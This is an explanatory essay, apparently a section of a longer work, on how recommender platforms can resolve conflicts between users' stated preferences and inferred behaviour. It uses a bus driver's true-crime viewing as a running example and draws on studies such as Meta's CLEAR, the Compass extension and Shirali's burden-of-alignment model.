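Suppose the bus driver's recommender fills his feed with true crime because it has inferred that he wants it five nights a week. In two interviews a month apart, he says he wants it two nights a week. At least six causes can produce this gap, and the right response depends on the cause, so the platform should look for the cause before it changes the feed.

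### Finding the cause

The table lists the causes in a sensible order for testing, starting with the cheapest to check.

| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in either measure | The gap shrinks when researchers ask again or use another month's log | Collect more data before changing anything |
| A misread signal | The gap comes from one kind of behaviour, which the user doesn't recognise as a choice | Stop counting that behaviour as interest |
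| Temptation | The user regrets particular evenings and chooses differently when choosing in advance | Let the user set limits, and rank by them |
| An answer given to look good | The answer changes in private, or when the user will actually get what they ask for | Keep the behavioural inference |
| A real change of mind | The user can explain what changed, and recent behaviour is moving towards the answer | Discount the older log |
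| Influence by the system | The user wanted less before using the feed, and a holdout group still does | Change the feature responsible, and ask whether the user welcomes the shift |

Suppose the log shows true crime on 20 of the driver's last 28 nights. Two nights a week would be only 8. The log showed 19 nights the month before, and he gave the same answer at both interviews, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap of 12 nights.

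On 5 of the 20 nights, he had fallen asleep, and every true-crime video started automatically after he last touched the screen. The platform can stop counting those nights without asking him anything, which leaves a gap of 7.

The driver remembers the other 7 nights and says he had meant to go to bed. He may have given in to temptation, or he may be telling the interviewer what he thinks sounds respectable. To find out, the platform could ask him on a Sunday morning whether he wants a feed that limits true crime to two nights a week. If he declines, he probably overstated his wish to cut back. If he accepts and then lifts the limit late on Wednesday, that proves little, because people who struggle with temptation do that. His choice the following Sunday is better evidence.

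If the driver had changed his mind, his viewing would probably be falling, but it has stayed at about 20 nights. It is harder to rule out that the system is influencing him, because influence, like temptation, can leave him watching more than he wants. Which of the two is the cause affects who should change. If similar users without autoplay watch true crime on only 9 nights, the platform should change autoplay instead of expecting the driver to resist it.

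*CLEAR*, a study from Meta (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence on how common these causes are. In it, 393 users reviewed 7,261 interests that the company's software had inferred about them, and rejected about 11.5%. In 41% of rejections, they had viewed the content without being interested in it. In 29% the interest had been temporary, and in 21% the inference reflected no personal interest at all. Misread signals and outdated interests therefore seem to cause many of the errors users notice. Temptation had no category of its own, and some users may have reported it as viewing without interest.

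### What each response can fix

Asking again is the right response when the disagreement comes from noise, and it can also reveal a change of mind. It does little when the cause is temptation, because the driver will keep giving the same sincere answer on Sundays and keep watching on Wednesdays.

A platform can give survey answers more weight in its ranking. Suppose its model predicts a 70% chance that the driver will finish a true-crime video and a 20% chance that he will be glad of it the next day. For a programme about novels, the chances are 45% and 60%. With a weight of 1 on finishing and w on being glad, the scores are

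true crime: 0.70 + 0.20w

novels: 0.45 + 0.60w

True crime ranks first until w reaches 0.625. An informed trade-off choice could help the platform decide whether to set w above or below that. The platform has to predict most survey answers from other people's, so survey weights are better at correcting errors shared by many users than errors peculiar to the driver.

Leaving the behavioural inference in place makes sense if the driver answered to make a good impression, or if the gap between his answer and the inference is no larger than his usual inconsistency. It is a poor response if the system misread his behaviour, because the feed will keep acting on the error.

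Letting users read and edit what the system inferred works best when the system has misread a signal or kept an outdated interest, because the user often knows at once what went wrong. In CLEAR, Meta's software lists the inferred interests in plain language, and users can add or suppress them. The software stores these edits separately from its own inferences, and the edits take precedence until the user changes them.

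The edits affect which videos users receive. On the day Instagram users added new interests, they received a matching video for an average of 79.6% of those interests. In a randomised experiment, turning off all the components that act on edits lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points.

Users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched interests they had declared, and 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on each matching one and were slightly more likely to skip it. A platform that judged the edits by watch time alone might conclude that users had been wrong about what they wanted. The comparison isn't randomised, though, so the matching videos may have been shorter or less well made.

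### When later behaviour contradicts an instruction

Meta brought similar controls to Facebook in October 2026. Instagram had offered a version in the United States since December 2025, according to TecnoAndroid's *Facebook, con Your Algorithm spieghi all'IA cosa vuoi vedere*. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that Facebook users can list topics they want to see and describe in their own words what they want more or less of. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask why.

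Large language models interpret the text, and the ranking combines it with what Facebook has already learned from the user's engagement. Meta says recommendations respond within the same session. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, describes a user who wants more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos, which would be hard to express by clicking. She adds that users can influence the feed but can't fully determine it.

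The announcement doesn't specify how long an instruction lasts or what happens when later behaviour contradicts it. Suppose the driver writes "less true crime" on Sunday and watches three true-crime videos on Wednesday. If Facebook treats his instruction as one more signal, his viewing may gradually outweigh it without his knowing. If Facebook always follows the instruction, it may miss a real change of mind until he remembers to edit what he wrote.

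CLEAR's rule of precedence is one way to decide what to do when the inference and the check disagree. Guo and colleagues state that the system operates on both Instagram and Facebook, but they don't mention the October controls by name. Storing an instruction permanently also doesn't guarantee that recommendations will match it. In another randomised experiment, a stronger filter reduced the share of suppressed interests that reappeared in recommendations by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% after 28 days, compared with the existing filter. The paper gives only these relative reductions, not how often unwanted topics still come back.

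Trattner argues that a platform's response should depend on what the user asked for. Reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. In his view, a pause should last for the stated period even if the user reads a related article, whereas "show less" can adapt to later behaviour as long as the platform explains this. He also wants platforms to explain what they will show instead. Outsiders could test whether a platform keeps its promises by checking if an excluded topic returns early.

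European law doesn't settle how to act when the inference and the check disagree. As Trattner explains, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't use profiling. European Commission guidelines from 2025 go further for children by recommending feedback controls with lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

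A platform could also ask the user about the contradiction. If the driver has watched true crime on several nights since giving his instruction, the platform could show him both facts on a Sunday and let him keep, change or cancel the instruction. OpenAI's rule for the lava cake lets a user's latest explicit instruction override an earlier one, but watching a video isn't an explicit instruction.

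### Asking people while they scroll

Many people never open a settings page, so Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, put questions about users' preferences in the feed. Their browser extension, also called Compass, works on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write what they want to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts" or "video games". When the extension cannot determine whether a video fits one of these preferences, it prompts the user for an answer. It may also suggest a new preference after someone dislikes a video, and it periodically summarises what they have been watching.

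Compass then changes the feed. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something the user wants more of, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend similar ones. If that isn't enough, it inserts matching videos directly. It also keeps videos the user wants to avoid from appearing.

Eight people used Compass over 10 days, while seven used a version that made them open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. Each person could complete up to five half-hour sessions.

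| Result | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Preference refinements per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching what people wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Feeling of control over the feed, out of 7 | 5.28 | 4.19 |

All four differences were statistically significant. One person with the separate page forgot that the system existed. Compass users did not find their version significantly harder to use, and their feeds were about as varied as the other group's. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw, how purposefully they felt they scrolled or whether they considered their time well spent.

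The study was small, and the researchers recruited participants through personal connections and assigned them to the two versions alternately instead of at random. The share of matching videos was also higher partly because Compass itself inserted 107 videos. The watch-time result is more informative, because participants could have skipped the videos they had asked for.

These preferences fall short of considered preferences. Participants mostly named topics, such as the Champions League or the Beatles, and seldom addressed how long they watched or whether they felt compelled to. Compass didn't tell them about delayed consequences or make them give up one thing for another. It also asked its questions while people were scrolling, when the driver would be least likely to favour going to bed. YouTube's log also now contains views and likes made by software, which anyone who later checks YouTube's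 inferences about a Compass user would need to separate from the user's own.

### How far ahead a user has to look

Without such tools, users can try to train the algorithm by refusing tempting content. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks when this is worth the effort. The paper's model uses the two selves that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. The deliberate self decides whether to start watching, and the impulsive self determines how long the viewing lasts. The algorithm is designed to maximize viewing time and uses each acceptance or refusal to infer what kind of user it has.

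Suppose true crime is worth 8 to the driver's deliberate self each time, and a programme about novels is worth 10. True crime holds him longer, and enough other users prefer it for the algorithm to offer it by default. If he refuses once, he loses 8, but the algorithm learns what kind of user he is and offers novels from then on, which gains him 2 each time. He needs four later recommendations to make up the loss, or five counting the one he refused. In general, refusing pays only if

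horizon > r(novels) / (r(novels) − r(true crime))

where r is the value to the deliberate self and the horizon is roughly how many recommendations ahead the user takes into account. Shirali calls the minimum horizon the burden of alignment. Here it is 10 / (10 − 8) = 5. If the driver looks less far ahead, he accepts true crime every time, and the algorithm has in effect trained him.

A button that signals disinterest can reduce the burden, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. Suppose pressing it lowers the driver's payoff by 0.5 and true crime holds his attention twice as long as novels do. He can then press the button and still watch true crime almost half the time, because at that rate true crime no longer brings the algorithm more viewing than novels would. His first step now yields about 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 instead of nothing. He gives up 4.5 and recovers it after 2.25 later recommendations,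 so the required horizon falls to 3.25.

| Value of true crime (novels = 10) | Horizon without the button | Horizon with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 |

The burden is greatest when the tempting content is almost as good as the alternative, but the user also has less to gain in that case. If the button takes too much effort to use, the advantage disappears.

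The real burden is probably heavier than in the model. In the model, users know how much they value each kind of content and the algorithm has accurate information about how each kind of user behaves, so one refusal can be enough. A real recommender may need many refusals, and it may misinterpret them. The deliberate self also makes every decision to start watching in the model, but the driver's deliberate self may not be in control at midnight. The button helps only if the platform acts on it, and Barua and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that negative feedback on YouTube has limited effect.

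Researchers could measure the burden on users of real platforms. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, the effort a user must make to show a recommender that their preferences in a category have changed. It applies the measure to public ratings of books on Amazon to study whether that effort has increased over time.

### The dispute over paternalism

If the driver's Sunday answers override what he does on Wednesdays, a critic could call the platform paternalistic. He is an adult who knows what the videos do to his sleep. He may regret them only mildly and still think they were worth it. People also tend to report regret after the pleasure has passed, when only the bad effects remain. And a company that can dismiss users' behaviour because they "really" want something else could justify almost any feed.

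Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses Frankfurt's account of desire to argue for the other side. On this account, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse, so a feed that learns from uninformative behaviour can frustrate the aims they care about most. Lazar and colleagues add that people may underestimate harms that build up slowly, and that they cannot express a wish for healthier public debate through any single click. A system that follows behaviour is not neutral either, because it favours the driver's impulses at midnight over his plans on Sunday.

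Prompting people to reflect can also change what they want. Brown imagines a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents and starts wanting to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. Brown accepts that people partly create themselves in this way. But if a platform asks the questions, it gains some influence over who its users become.

The charge of paternalism is much stronger when a platform acts on its own prediction than when it follows the user's instruction. If the driver sets a limit on true crime that he can see and remove, the platform is carrying out his decision. But if the platform hides true crime because a model predicts he will regret it, the platform is overriding his behaviour on the basis of another inference.

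The difficult case is a user who asks the platform not to let him change his mind at midnight. A short delay, like the one in the Digital Addiction experiment, is a reasonable compromise. He can still watch, but the delay gives him time to remember why he set the limit.

Brown favours recommenders that users can control and that explain their suggestions. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) objects that people need to know what to adjust to use such controls, and many only sense that something is wrong with their feed. A statement such as "you watched true crime on 15 nights" may help them more than an empty text box.

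### What asking costs

Platforms have practical reasons to rely on behaviour rather than on what users say. As Kim and colleagues note, they can quickly turn behaviour into measures of success without asking users for anything. Acting on what users say can also reduce viewing, at least at first, which lowers revenue for platforms that sell advertising. Engagement and satisfaction rose together in Meta's test on Reels, but they are most likely to conflict when users face temptation.

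Computing costs matter too. Guo and colleagues estimate that inferring readable interests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model, would cost about 216 times as much as with a small model of the size Meta trained for the task. The small model did slightly better than Gemini on the first ten interests it listed for each user, but worse on whole profiles.

Checking preferences with users takes their time and attention. Only a small minority use the controls platforms already offer, according to Lazar and colleagues. Removing algorithmic ranking would also leave users with work to do, because they would have to search through everything posted by the accounts they follow. A platform should therefore ask only when the answer could change what it does and the error would matter. It shouldn't need to ask the driver about videos that played while he slept, but it should ask about seven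 unwanted late nights a month.

Most users will never answer, so the platform also has to choose defaults for them, which it can base on a check of a smaller group. If most late-night viewers in the check want autoplay to stop at eleven, the platform could make that the default and let anyone turn autoplay back on. The people who answer may be unusually keen to cut back, so the platform should then track how many users reverse the default. It will need to interpret that number carefully, because some users will turn autoplay back on at midnight and others will never find the setting.
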